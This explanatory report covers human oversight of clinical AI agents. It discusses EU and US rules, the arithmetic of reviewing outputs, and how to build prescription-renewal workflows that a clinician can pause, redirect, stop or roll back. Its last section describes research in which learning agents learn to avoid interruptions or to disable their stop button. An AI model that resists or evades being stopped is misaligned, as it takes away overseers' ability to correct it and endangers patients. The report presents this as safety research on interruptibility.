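*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework that grew from a 2025 research seminar on human oversight. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Someone has to assign the role and train the person who fills it. Under the framework, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a hospital cannot show that its oversight works by counting signatures.

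Oversight can reduce harm in three increasingly demanding ways. In the paper's example, a tool looks for acute bleeding on head CT scans. The least demanding way is handover, where the radiologist takes over a scan that the tool cannot process. The next is error detection, where the radiologist must find a bleed that the tool missed. The most demanding is synergy, where the radiologist and tool together do better than either alone. This requires the radiologist to correct the tool's wrong flags and leave the right ones unchanged.

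In the example, the tool highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of bleeding. Radiologists or emergency clinicians review the flags, interpret the images and decide on treatment. All of this belongs to the framework's "task layer." A separate "oversight layer" includes a senior radiologist who audits decisions, a clinical safety officer who watches for drift (a change in the tool's performance over time), and software that records diagnoses for audit. It also includes the time the hospital sets aside for reviewing outputs and the channels of communication between front-line and senior radiologists.

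Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient provides real-time oversight. A system designer who tracks results over many scans and retrains the tool provides systemic oversight. A hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to demand retraining provides compliance oversight. If the hospital bought the tool, the officer can demand only what the contract or the law allows.

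The layers of oversight matter because one radiologist sees too few cases to judge a tool, while a safety officer who sees enough cases can't help the patient being treated now. Suppose a software update raises the share of bleeds a tool misses from 4% to 8%. A radiologist who sees two bleeds a week would probably notice nothing for months, whereas a safety officer with results from twenty hospitals could see the change quickly.

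The framework doesn't make clear whether the front-line radiologist is a user or an overseer. In the head-scan example, the front-line radiologist uses the tool and a senior colleague oversees the work, but in the example of real-time oversight, a radiologist who corrects the report is the overseer. Many hospitals will want one person to do both jobs, but they should decide this openly and give that person time for oversight in addition to the time for reading scans. The paper provides a definition, a template and a list of open problems. Other researchers will have to test whether hospitals that fill in the template harm fewer patients.

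### What the EU AI Act requires

European law divides the work of oversight between the developer and the hospital. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, or to identify measures for the hospital to put in place. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 also lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate.

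| What the overseer must be able to do | An example in a clinic | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | A radiologist knows that the tool does badly on blurred scans | How much the overseer must know, and who checks |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A hospital shows staff past cases in which colleagues accepted a wrong output | Whether awareness is enough to reduce the bias |
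| Interpret the output correctly | A physician knows whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance | How the developer should test understanding |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A physician cancels a prepared order | How much explanation a hospital may demand for doing so |
| Intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A nurse pauses an agent partway through a discharge | What a safe state is for a particular patient |

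A clinician can have all of these abilities without using them. Article 26 comes closer to daily practice because it binds the "deployer," usually the hospital. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, quote its central duty, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." Competence and training correspond to epistemic access, and authority to part of causal power. "Support" could include time, but the article does not specify how much, and it does not mention motivation.

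A hospital must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs, keep its automatic logs and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system endangers patients even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues argue that hospitals must in practice train staff in AI because they have a duty to assign competent overseers. They cite a European study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

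When these duties begin depends on the type of tool. Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 for high-risk systems. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2027 for AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device needing outside assessment, which includes most diagnostic tools. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving that date to August 2028. Hospitals should check the Act's current text for each product before assuming that Articles 14 and 26 already apply to them.

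A tool's risk class can also leave it outside both articles. Dennstädt and colleagues place appointment scheduling in the lowest class, which carries no specific legal duties. Yet the agent in Liu and Liu's warfarin example caused harm largely by moving a blood test and closing a reminder. A regulator would probably treat an agent that follows a clinical protocol as more than a scheduler, but the classification of medical devices depends heavily on the manufacturer's declared purpose.

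*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) compares the Act with the EU's older Medical Device Regulation, using the example of a tool that sorts prostate MRI scans. When the tool is highly confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. Radiologists see only the other scans, which reduced their workload by 12.5% in one study. The power to override an output is of little use for the cleared scans, because nobody looks at them before the patient gets the result. Oversight of these scans has to come from later review, and Article 14 of the AI Act does not specify how many a radiologist should check.

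Shojaei and colleagues found that human oversight falls mainly under the AI Act, since the device regulation only partly covers it, and that guidance on it remains limited. Unlike the AI Act, however, the device regulation requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents. Such increases can give early warning of drift, so a hospital that reports small errors to the manufacturer helps make systemic oversight possible.

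### Independent review in US law

In American law, the clinician's judgement matters earlier, in determining whether software is a medical device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a device only if it works with medical information, does not analyse medical images or signals, and supports recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

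The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this last condition in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how it reaches its recommendations, and what data and testing it is based on. The clinician should also learn when patient information is missing. The guidance treats urgent decisions differently because a clinician who must act quickly is unlikely to have time for independent review. The 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

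This test depends on what the software enables a clinician to do, so a product can pass by showing its sources and reasoning even if busy physicians never open them. The software then avoids the regulator's review because a clinician can check it, which leaves the clinician's check as one of the few that remain. Language models add a difficulty because they can produce a fluent rationale that does not describe how they reached their answer. A physician can usefully compare the rationale with a guideline or the chart, but this does not show how the software reached its answer.

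### The American Medical Association's framework for agents

*AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA's October 2026 framework for AI agents, which makes clinical authority depend on evidence, also requires an agent's performance to stay high. The framework puts this into practice through four questions, which cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. Bruce says the questions are meant to guide liability and licensing.

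The framework is slightly in tension with the policy the AMA's delegates adopted in June, that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, because an agent with authority over a clinical function is hard to describe as merely assistive. The two positions are compatible if a physician sets the agent's limits, but the physician then needs the time and information to set them well.

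In its 2025 statement on federal AI policy, the AMA asked for liability to be divided appropriately and for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. At the end of October it followed with a more detailed account of who should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI, according to Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* In its guidance for health systems, the AMA lists executive accountability as the first pillar, followed by steps that include evaluating vendors and monitoring tools in use.

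Before a hospital can apply a principle like "authority through evidence", someone must decide how many cases an agent has to handle, who judges them, and how far its performance may fall before it loses a task. The AI Act and the FDA's guidance leave similar gaps, since neither sets a minimum time for reviewing an output, a maximum number of outputs per reviewer, or the share of errors a reviewer should catch.

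### The arithmetic of review

Those missing numbers largely determine whether oversight is possible. In an invented example, an AI tool in a large clinic produces 200 outputs a day, such as prepared orders and draft replies to patients, and a careful review of each takes three minutes, including any corrections. Reviewing them all would take 10 hours, more than a full day's work for a physician who sees no patients. If the clinic sets aside two hours a day, the physician can give each output 36 seconds or review 40 of them carefully.

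Suppose also that 5% of the outputs contain an error that matters, which makes 10 errors a day. A careful review catches 70% of the errors in the outputs it covers, and a 36-second look catches 30%. The number of errors left is

outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate),

so careful review of everything leaves 200 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 3 errors a day. For the third row of the table, suppose that the clinic has a rule for choosing risky outputs, and that the 40 it selects contain 6 of the 10 errors. The yearly figures assume 250 working days.

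| How the physician reviews the 200 outputs | Hours a day | Errors caught a day | Errors left a day | Errors left a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of all 200 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 750 |
| 36-second look at all 200 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1,750 |
| Careful review of 40 that a rule selects | 2 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 1,450 |
| Careful review of 40 chosen at random | 2 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 2,150 |

Cutting the review from ten hours to two by working faster leaves an extra 1,000 errors a year, even though a physician approves every output in both cases. A 36-second approval would also probably not meet Liu and Liu's requirement that authorisation be informed and specific to the case. With two hours available, the physician protects more patients by reading selected outputs properly than by glancing at them all. However, this depends on the rule used to select outputs, and it means releasing 160 outputs that nobody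 has checked.

The random sample protects the fewest patients, but unlike the selected outputs, it lets the clinic estimate how often the tool is wrong overall, including in cases that the rule classifies as safe. Each day, the physician could spend 90 minutes on 30 selected outputs and 30 minutes on 10 random ones. At a 5% error rate, the random outputs would contain about one error every two days, so the clinic would need some weeks of results to learn much.

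In this example, improving the tool reduces missed errors more than improving the review does. If the error rate fell from 5% to 1%, the tool would make 2 errors a day, and 36-second reviews would miss 1.4 of them, compared with the 3 missed in ten hours of careful review with the weaker tool. If the physician then became less vigilant and caught only 10% of errors, 1.8 would remain. Patients would still be safer than before, but the physician would spend two hours a day to catch one error every five days. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are, which can range from a misspelt name to a tenfold overdose.

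The example leaves out correct outputs that the physician wrongly changes, and it treats the catch rate as known. A real clinic would need to take that rate from experiments or measure it by planting known errors among the outputs. The clinic could do the time calculation before buying the tool.

### Whether the clinician should carry the responsibility

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) objects to this whole arrangement, arguing that it shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe. The recommendation assumes that clinicians who already work at the limits of their time and attention can also reliably detect the errors of complex systems. The paper also notes that emergency departments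 often use unregulated, locally developed risk scores, and that primary care often uses unregulated, general-purpose language models.

In their example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they have to document the decision, justify not doing a biopsy and reassure the patient. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient's diagnosis is delayed and the endocrinologist may be liable.

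On paper, this endocrinologist meets most of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. They can reject the flag, they have the images, and they know how to read them. But disagreeing with the tool is harder than agreeing with it, because it brings extra work and a possible lawsuit. Article 14 lets the doctor disregard an output but doesn't reduce that work or legal risk, so a conscientious doctor may still order a biopsy that they think the patient does not need.

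But the example does not count against having a clinician there, because without the endocrinologist the false alarm might have led straight to a biopsy. The objection is most convincing when a clinician has no time to check the output or no independent way to do so, as with a risk score built from hundreds of variables. It is an argument against treating the clinician as the final guarantor of the tool's safety.

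*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, describes how several parties can share the work of oversight. Regulators or national accreditation laboratories can do some of it centrally, but hospitals must do some locally because a tool may perform differently in their setting. A large share still falls to the individual clinician in the room, who presumably knows the patient and the surroundings. That share grows whenever a regulator, laboratory or hospital neglects its own.

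In the thyroid case, the developer could measure how often the tool flags harmless cysts and show that figure beside the flag. The hospital could test the tool on its own ultrasound machines, agree in advance on what a doctor needs to record when overriding a flag, and automatically book a follow-up scan after each override. The endocrinologist would still decide about the biopsy, but overriding the tool would take less effort, and if the override was wrong, the follow-up scan would give the patient a second chance at a diagnosis.

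The AI Act partly supports this reply because it places its oversight duties on developers and hospitals, and none directly on the doctors a hospital employs. The conditions for meaningful oversight also support it, because clinicians cannot build a stop control, publish a tool's error rates or give themselves more time.

Dividing the duties can also create new ways to avoid them. A developer that knows its tool is unreliable can write in the instructions that a clinician must verify every output. Article 26 obliges hospitals to follow the instructions, so the hospital must then make up for the product's weakness, and it may pass that duty on to whoever is on shift. In the invented clinic, verifying every output would take ten hours a day. Hospitals could ask any developer that relies on such an instruction to state how long verification took in testing and what share of the errors the reviewers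 caught. Before signing the contract, they would then know how many reviewers they needed and whether they could afford the tool.

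## How to build a workflow that a clinician can interrupt

Having time to review an agent's work is of little use if the reviewer cannot stop the agent cleanly. An interruptible workflow is an automated sequence of steps that a person can stop at any point without harming the patient or losing work. Few agents work this way. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user gives an instruction and the agent works alone until it finishes. A user who has second thoughts must either wait for a result that may be wrong or interrupt the agent and lose everything done so far.

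Suppose an agent renews prescriptions for a clinic. A patient takes 20 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure and has five tablets left. The agent reads the chart, drafts an order for 90 more, sends it to the pharmacy, books a routine blood test and closes the task. Meanwhile, another hospital sends a result showing that the patient's potassium is 6.1 mmol/L, high enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. Lisinopril can raise potassium further, so the physician who sees the result wants to stop the drug. What the physician needs from the software depends on which steps the agent has completed.

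### Pausing, redirecting and stopping

Pausing an agent holds its work in place while somebody checks something. The physician might pause the renewal to find out whether damaged blood cells in the sample had falsely raised the potassium reading. Redirecting changes the instructions and lets the agent continue, perhaps by drafting a prescription for amlodipine, a blood pressure drug that does not raise potassium. Stopping ends the agent's task and leaves the rest to people.

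Redirecting is the hardest for the software to handle, because the agent has to work out which finished steps still hold. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six language models during 165 tasks on websites such as shops and maps, usually about 60% of the way through. When the interruption added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks, and the others 23% to 44%. Newer models would probably do better, and none of the tasks was clinical. The study also has no comparison with agents given the full instructions from the start, so some failures may reflect hard tasks rather than the interruption.

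*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested five families of models on four tasks and found that models that did well without interruptions did not always do well when interrupted. A hospital therefore cannot infer from a tool's accuracy how well it will handle a correction partway through a task. Until someone has tested this, a clinician should check a revised plan as carefully as a new one.

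Insulin pumps offer a narrower kind of redirection. People with type 1 diabetes may need far more insulin than usual during an illness, and the pump's safety limits can prevent the algorithm from supplying it. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* examines a system that lets the user request more intensive delivery while automatic control continues. A manufacturer can test a predefined request like this much more thoroughly than a free-text instruction. A renewal agent could likewise offer a few fixed choices, such as "shorter supply" or "hold until the blood test."

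A stop control also needs a defined scope. Stopping one step would block the lisinopril order, but the agent might still text the patient that the medicine is ready unless all its work for that patient is stopped. If the agent missed the potassium result because it cannot read results from other hospitals, it will miss them for every patient tested elsewhere, and somebody should stop the tool across the clinic. The control should state its scope in plain words, because a physician who believes they have stopped everything will not look for what is still running.

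Anyone on duty should be able to stop a single step or all of the tool's work for one patient. Deciding who can stop the tool across the whole clinic is harder, because that can leave hundreds of other patients waiting for medicines. One solution is to let any clinician pause the tool everywhere and require a safety officer to confirm or lift the pause within an hour. These rules are based on design judgement, not trials.

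### Checkpoints and held orders

A checkpoint is a saved record of where a task stands. For the renewal, it would hold the chart data the agent read and when it read them, the draft order, the finished and pending steps, and what a person would need to reverse each finished step. Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's own state, which software can always roll back, from the state of the world, which it can only partly roll back. If the clinic restores a checkpoint from before the agent sent the order, the pharmacy still has the order, but the agent has no record of sending it and may send another. To prevent this, the clinic has to store the log of outside effects separately, so that restoring a checkpoint doesn't change it.

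Zhai and colleagues' method for redirecting an agent finds the earliest action that has lasting outside effects and conflicts with the new instruction. It returns to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for everything done since, and plans again. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks such as arranging travel, the results were about as good as those from starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many finished steps. A clinic would need to modify the method. If the agent had sent the lisinopril order and then booked the blood test, the method would cancel both, even though the patient now needs the test more urgently.

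Restoring an old state can also erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this with text files that an agent had edited and somebody else had later changed. Restoring the saved copy deleted the later change in every test. A more careful method left the file alone if it found later changes. Another merged the versions to remove only the agent's edit, and left the decision to a person if both edits touched the same line. In a patient's record, going back to this morning's version could delete an allergy that a nurse added at noon. The experiments covered only a few small files, but they are enough to show that "restore the previous version" is the wrong command for a shared record.

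Many agents cannot reverse their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, calls rollback "the rarest capability." In the vast majority of the systems it covers, an agent that took an irreversible action because of a bad record could not return to a known-good state. The survey points out that when software takes an action, it must also record how to reverse it. A hospital cannot add this information after something has gone wrong.

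An order is much easier to stop before it is released. The workflow should therefore separate preparing an order from releasing it, and the agent should be able to do only the first. Developers already have software for this. Genkit's documentation page *Agent interrupts* describes how a tool can pause before a risky operation and ask a person to approve or reject it. When the work resumes, the software checks the reply against the session history and refuses to restart an operation whose contents have changed. This prevents a physician who approves 10 mg of a drug from unknowingly releasing 20 mg.

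Some clinical evidence supports holding orders. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert that suggested blood pressure drugs for patients with chronic kidney disease and offered primary care physicians an order with the boxes already ticked. When physicians placed that order, they signed it only about a third of the time. The study's explanation is that most had accepted the suggestion and then changed their minds. If the alert had sent the order at the first click, patients would have received drugs their physicians had decided against. The study does not establish that dropping those orders was right in each case, and some patients may have missed a drug they needed.

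Holding an order does not catch every mistake. One patient in the same study saw losartan, another blood pressure drug, on a visit summary and wrote that they had never taken it. The physician, who had signed the order, replied that there had probably been a misunderstanding and removed the drug. The patient caught the error because the clinic had shared the record.

### Which actions can be undone

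Designers can sort an agent's actions by how well people could reverse them, then use that to decide where the agent must wait. Zhai and colleagues borrow their categories from database engineering, which has long distinguished actions a program can undo exactly from those it can only compensate for. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, each with a default rule. The examples in the table apply these five classes to the renewal.

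| Class | Default rule | Example from the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Act alone | Read the latest potassium result |
| Restorable | Act, then notify | Save a private draft of the order |
| Compensable, or reversible at a cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget | Book a blood test that the clinic can cancel for a fee |
| Hard to recover | Ask each time | Send the order to the pharmacy, where cancelling may take a phone call |
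| Irreversible | Never act alone | Tell the patient that the potassium is normal |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for a true undo. The software must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or program reversing the action must have the authority to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A private draft meets all three. Under a strict reading, an order becomes irreversible once an outside pharmacy receives it. In practice, a clinician needs to know whether anybody can still keep the tablets from the patient. That changes by the hour, so the software should check the state of the order at the moment of interruption instead of relying on a label assigned when the clinic bought the tool.

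The labels depend on judgement. In one test, a reviewer rated how reversible 148 software actions were, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system. The ratings matched the draft labels in only 75 cases, and in 67 of the other 73 the reviewer rated the action less reversible than its label. The reviewer was one of the two researchers, so the check was not independent, but it suggests that people who write such labels tend to overestimate how reversible actions are. Waghmare and Sufi treat any action without a label as irreversible, which is a sensible default for hospitals too.

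Sorting actions does not necessarily reduce the number of approvals. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless tasks and counted 1,904 requests for approval, about 1.6 per task. A cruder rule requiring approval for everything except reading would have produced 1,895. At that rate, an agent that handled 200 renewals a day would ask for approval more than 300 times. To reduce that number, hospitals have to change the workflow. Zhai and colleagues recommend adding ways to cancel an action and moving irreversible steps to the end. For the renewal, the agent would finish every check before asking for a signature, so the physician would have to look only once.

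An undo button can mislead people about what it reverses. If a button labelled "Undo renewal" removed lisinopril from the chart but left the order at the pharmacy, it would be worse than no button, because the next clinician to open the chart would believe the patient was no longer taking the drug. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a screen that lists the steps a rollback would reverse and marks those it could not.

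### Interrupting the renewal at three points

A stopped workflow is in a safe state when the patient is protected and the next step is clear. The steps the clinic must take to reach that state differ at each stage of the renewal.

| When the physician interrupts | What the software can do | What people must do | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | Discard the draft and keep the chart review | Tell the patient to stop the remaining tablets, and repeat the test | No order is waiting and the patient knows what to take |
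| After the order | Send a cancellation and watch for a reply | Call the pharmacy if no confirmation arrives, and contact the patient | The pharmacy confirms that it will not dispense the drug, and the patient has stopped taking it |
| After dispensing | Show when the patient collected the tablets and draft a message | Reach the patient, choose another treatment and repeat the test | The patient confirms that they have stopped, and a named person is following up |

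If a clinician stops the agent before the order, the software has almost nothing to undo. But the patient still has five tablets at home and will probably take one tomorrow. If the agent reports only "renewal cancelled", the clinic may believe it has dealt with the problem.

Once the order has left the clinic, the physician depends on the pharmacy's software to cancel it. Many American clinics use CancelRx, which sends a cancellation along the same electronic route as the prescription. *CancelRx case study* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2003 finding that pharmacies later dispensed 5% of the drugs that clinicians had stopped. CancelRx has made cancelling more reliable, and *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* gives success rates of 92.4% and 93% from two earlier studies. These rates are good for a single prescription but less reassuring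 for an agent. If a fault led the agent to renew 200 prescriptions wrongly, a 93% success rate would leave about 14 active.

Watterson and colleagues interviewed medical assistants and pharmacists at a Wisconsin health system before and after it introduced CancelRx. Some cancellations failed because the patient had moved the prescription to another pharmacy. The clinic could not see the transfer, so an assistant had to find the prescription by phone. Three months after the launch, some assistants still did not know CancelRx existed. After nine months, some trusted it and had stopped calling pharmacies, while others still called about every message. Pharmacists received cancellations more easily but had more work and saw new kinds of error. *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies*, a 2026 review, lists technology that cannot discontinue old prescriptions as one cause of mistakes.

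These findings suggest that the renewal agent should show a cancellation as pending until the pharmacy confirms it, and pass it to a named person if no confirmation arrives within a set time. The agent should also look for older lisinopril prescriptions with refills left, because the patient could still refill those after the newest one is cancelled.

After the tablets have been dispensed, the software can't get them back. It can only speed up the next steps, for example by showing the patient's phone number and the nearest open laboratory. If the agent has already closed the task, somebody also has to reopen it. Otherwise, nobody may check the patient's potassium until the routine blood test in three months.

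### Lessons from closed-loop devices

Medicine already uses machines that act on patients without approval for each step. A closed-loop device measures something in the body and adjusts treatment in response. An automated insulin pump, for example, adjusts insulin as glucose changes, and other devices control anaesthesia, oxygen or blood pressure. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) sets out how manufacturers should design these devices. The guidance is not binding, and much of it refers to IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for such controllers.

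Both documents use the term "fallback mode" for the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops its automatic work. FDA recommends that this mode not impede a person who takes over. Designers should allow for that person's reaction time, access to the controls and training. In FDA's example, a sensor comes loose while a device is delivering a drug. The device alerts the user and continues at a preset rate. It also shows how much drug the patient has received, the history of vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device prompts the user to enter what treatment they gave in the meantime.

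A renewal agent needs a similar handover summary, short enough to read in half a minute. For the patient on lisinopril, it might show that the agent sent an order for 90 tablets at 10:42, that the pharmacy has not filled it, that the patient has five tablets at home, and that the agent had not seen the potassium result. When the clinician lets the agent continue, the agent should reread the chart and check for changes. Otherwise, an agent resuming from yesterday's checkpoint could renew a drug that the physician stopped overnight.

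Switching off an automated system is not always safe. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* explains that closed-loop insulin systems fall back to a background rate that the user has set in advance. If that rate is wrong, the patient's glucose may stay too high or too low. Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, describes a 10-year-old whose glucose sensor gave false readings when something pressed on it. The system suspended insulin, the child's glucose rebounded, and carers had to make 18 manual corrections during the two-week observation period. The case shows how an automatic stop can cause harm, although a single case cannot establish how often this happens.

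Prescriptions also have no single safe state. When a renewal is delayed, a week's supply of the current drug is a reasonable fallback, because it protects the patient until the clinic resolves the delay. It would be the wrong choice for a patient with a potassium of 6.1. But suddenly stopping clonidine, another blood pressure drug, can make blood pressure surge. Because the safe state depends on the drug and the reason for stopping, the clinician must be able to choose a different one from the default.

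The workflow also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. According to *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, users should be able to stop automatic glucose control safely for at least 15 minutes, for example to change a sensor, and must always be able to tell whether it is running. Every paused workflow has a limit on how long it can safely wait. If a patient has five days of tablets left and the pharmacy needs two days, an ordinary renewal with no worrying result can wait three days. If the physician has not replied after one day, the agent could alert a colleague, and after two it could alert the clinician on duty. It should not treat silence as approval. If the clinic wants the agent to send a short supply when time runs out, a clinician should approve that rule in advance and list the drugs and test results it covers. An urgent result, such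 as the potassium result, cannot wait and should go straight to the clinician on duty.

People often have to take over from an automated system without having asked to. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, a trial of two insulins in an older closed-loop system, recorded 1,194 exits from automatic mode. High glucose or limits on automatic delivery caused 58% of them, users caused 15%, and the remaining 27% had no identified cause. An agent will likewise often hand over to a clinician who is busy with something else, which is another reason to keep the summary short. The unexplained exits are a reason to follow FDA's advice to log every mode change and intervention.

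FDA also warns that a device can hide a patient's decline. If the device keeps adjusting a drug to hold blood pressure steady, the alarm that would have brought a nurse never sounds. An agent that renews lisinopril for two years could similarly hide that nobody has examined the patient. A clinic can prevent this by limiting how many renewals the agent may prepare between visits.

Finally, staff must keep the access rights and the skill to renew prescriptions themselves when the agent is off. FDA lists the loss of skill among the hazards of automation. Staff also need a list of unfinished renewals that they can open without the agent, preferably sorted by how many tablets each patient has left. A clinic could switch the agent off for one afternoon a month to keep staff in practice and check whether the list is complete.

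The device precedent has limits because an insulin pump controls one quantity and gets new readings every few minutes, whereas a renewal passes through several organisations and may go wrong weeks later. FDA's guidance also gives expert advice without testing its recommendations. Held orders and electronic cancellation have evidence from clinical use, while checkpoints and rollback have only been tested on simulated tasks and small files. The handover summary, the default for silence and the manual route are based on device practice and design reasoning. A hospital can test all of these mechanisms with a drill that interrupts made-up renewals at each of the three points, then measures how long staff take to reach the safe state and what remains active at the pharmacy.

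### Friction in the right place

Advice about friction seems to conflict. An interviewee in MedTech Spectrum's *Why Physician Oversight Will Define the Success of Agentic AI* wants overriding to be a normal clinical act with "friction-free" documentation. Zhuang and colleagues, who proposed the AI Resident, would deliberately slow clinicians down at high-risk transitions. *Beyond automation bias with a human signature*, a blog post from the vendor OpenCoreEMR, says many systems make acceptance the easiest option and argues that it should require more of the clinician.

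These positions are compatible because they concern different actions. Rejecting or stopping should take the clinician no more effort than accepting, but accepting a high-risk action may deserve an added check. For a routine renewal with normal test results, the physician could accept or reject with one click. If the potassium were high, the software could prompt the physician to enter the value before releasing the order, but rejecting would still take one click.

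Rejecting an output usually takes longer than accepting it. Suppose accepting a renewal takes 5 seconds and rejecting it takes 90, because the software requires a written reason. A physician who doubts 10 of the day's 60 renewals would spend about 14 minutes more rejecting them than accepting them. That extra time is needed only for the doubtful cases, where review is most valuable. A clinic still needs to know why clinicians reject outputs, but it can learn most of this from a short, optional list of reasons.

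Physicians overrode more than half of the kidney disease alerts, most often saying they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are reasons to wait rather than disagreements with the alert. If a screen offers only "accept" and "reject," a physician who needs more information has to choose an answer that does not fit. Adding a "not yet" button with a date for the next look would provide a pause in the sense used above.

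Making rejection easy could harm patients who need the drug, because a tired physician could clear a queue by rejecting everything, and patients would run out of tablets. After every rejection, the software should therefore set up a safe state, with a next step and a person responsible for it, so that the clinician does not have to. Added checks can also cause harm, especially a hard stop that blocks urgent treatment, so a clinic should reserve them for a few dangerous actions. The case for making rejection easier than approval rests on design reasoning, since neither the interview nor the vendor's post tests it.

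### Tools that ask for review

Some researchers want the tool itself to call for a human. Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, proposes a system that checks itself and passes the case to a person if it is too uncertain, its output doesn't fit the context, or it is no longer pursuing the right aims. Kadem and Al-Khazraji, in *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration*, would also monitor the clinician, using signals such as pupil size to detect mental overload or blind acceptance. Their system would first issue prompts that make the clinician think harder, then pause automated work, and finally withdraw from the collaboration. Neither proposal has clinical results yet.

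An agent that finds no potassium result from the past year should hold the renewal and ask. But in the example, the agent may have a normal result from last month and no access to the other hospital's records, so it would have no reason to ask.

Requests also take attention. *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* surveyed 838 people who use diabetes technology. Among those with automated insulin delivery, 49% had alarms or alerts several times a day, compared with 32% of those using only a glucose sensor. About 40% of the first group and 29% of the second found them annoying often or always. The groups may differ in other ways, so automation may not explain the whole gap. Pausing work because a clinician seems overloaded could add to the load, since someone has to deal with the paused cases.

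For these reasons, a tool's requests for review cannot replace a person's power to stop it, and the two also need separate mechanisms. In Genkit's examples, the pause happens inside the tool, when its code classifies an operation as risky. If the code classifies a risky operation as safe, the operation runs without a pause. A human stop should work from outside the tool, by withdrawing the agent's permission to use the prescribing system. The physician then wouldn't have to type "please stop" into a chat and rely on the agent to interpret it correctly.

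### Systems that learn from being stopped

An agent that learns from experience may learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns a small reward for sorting boxes indoors and a larger one for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather it went out. In a more troubling version, an agent learns to disable its stop button. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the goal as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

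Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, so that the agent does not learn about it as a feature of the task. At each moment, the probability that the agent takes action *a* is

θ*I* × π_INT(*a*) + (1 − θ*I*) × π(*a*).

Here π is the agent's normal behaviour, π_INT is what it does when someone interrupts it, such as standing still, and *I* indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption. The factor θ starts below 1, so that the agent can still explore, and rises towards 1 as it learns. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

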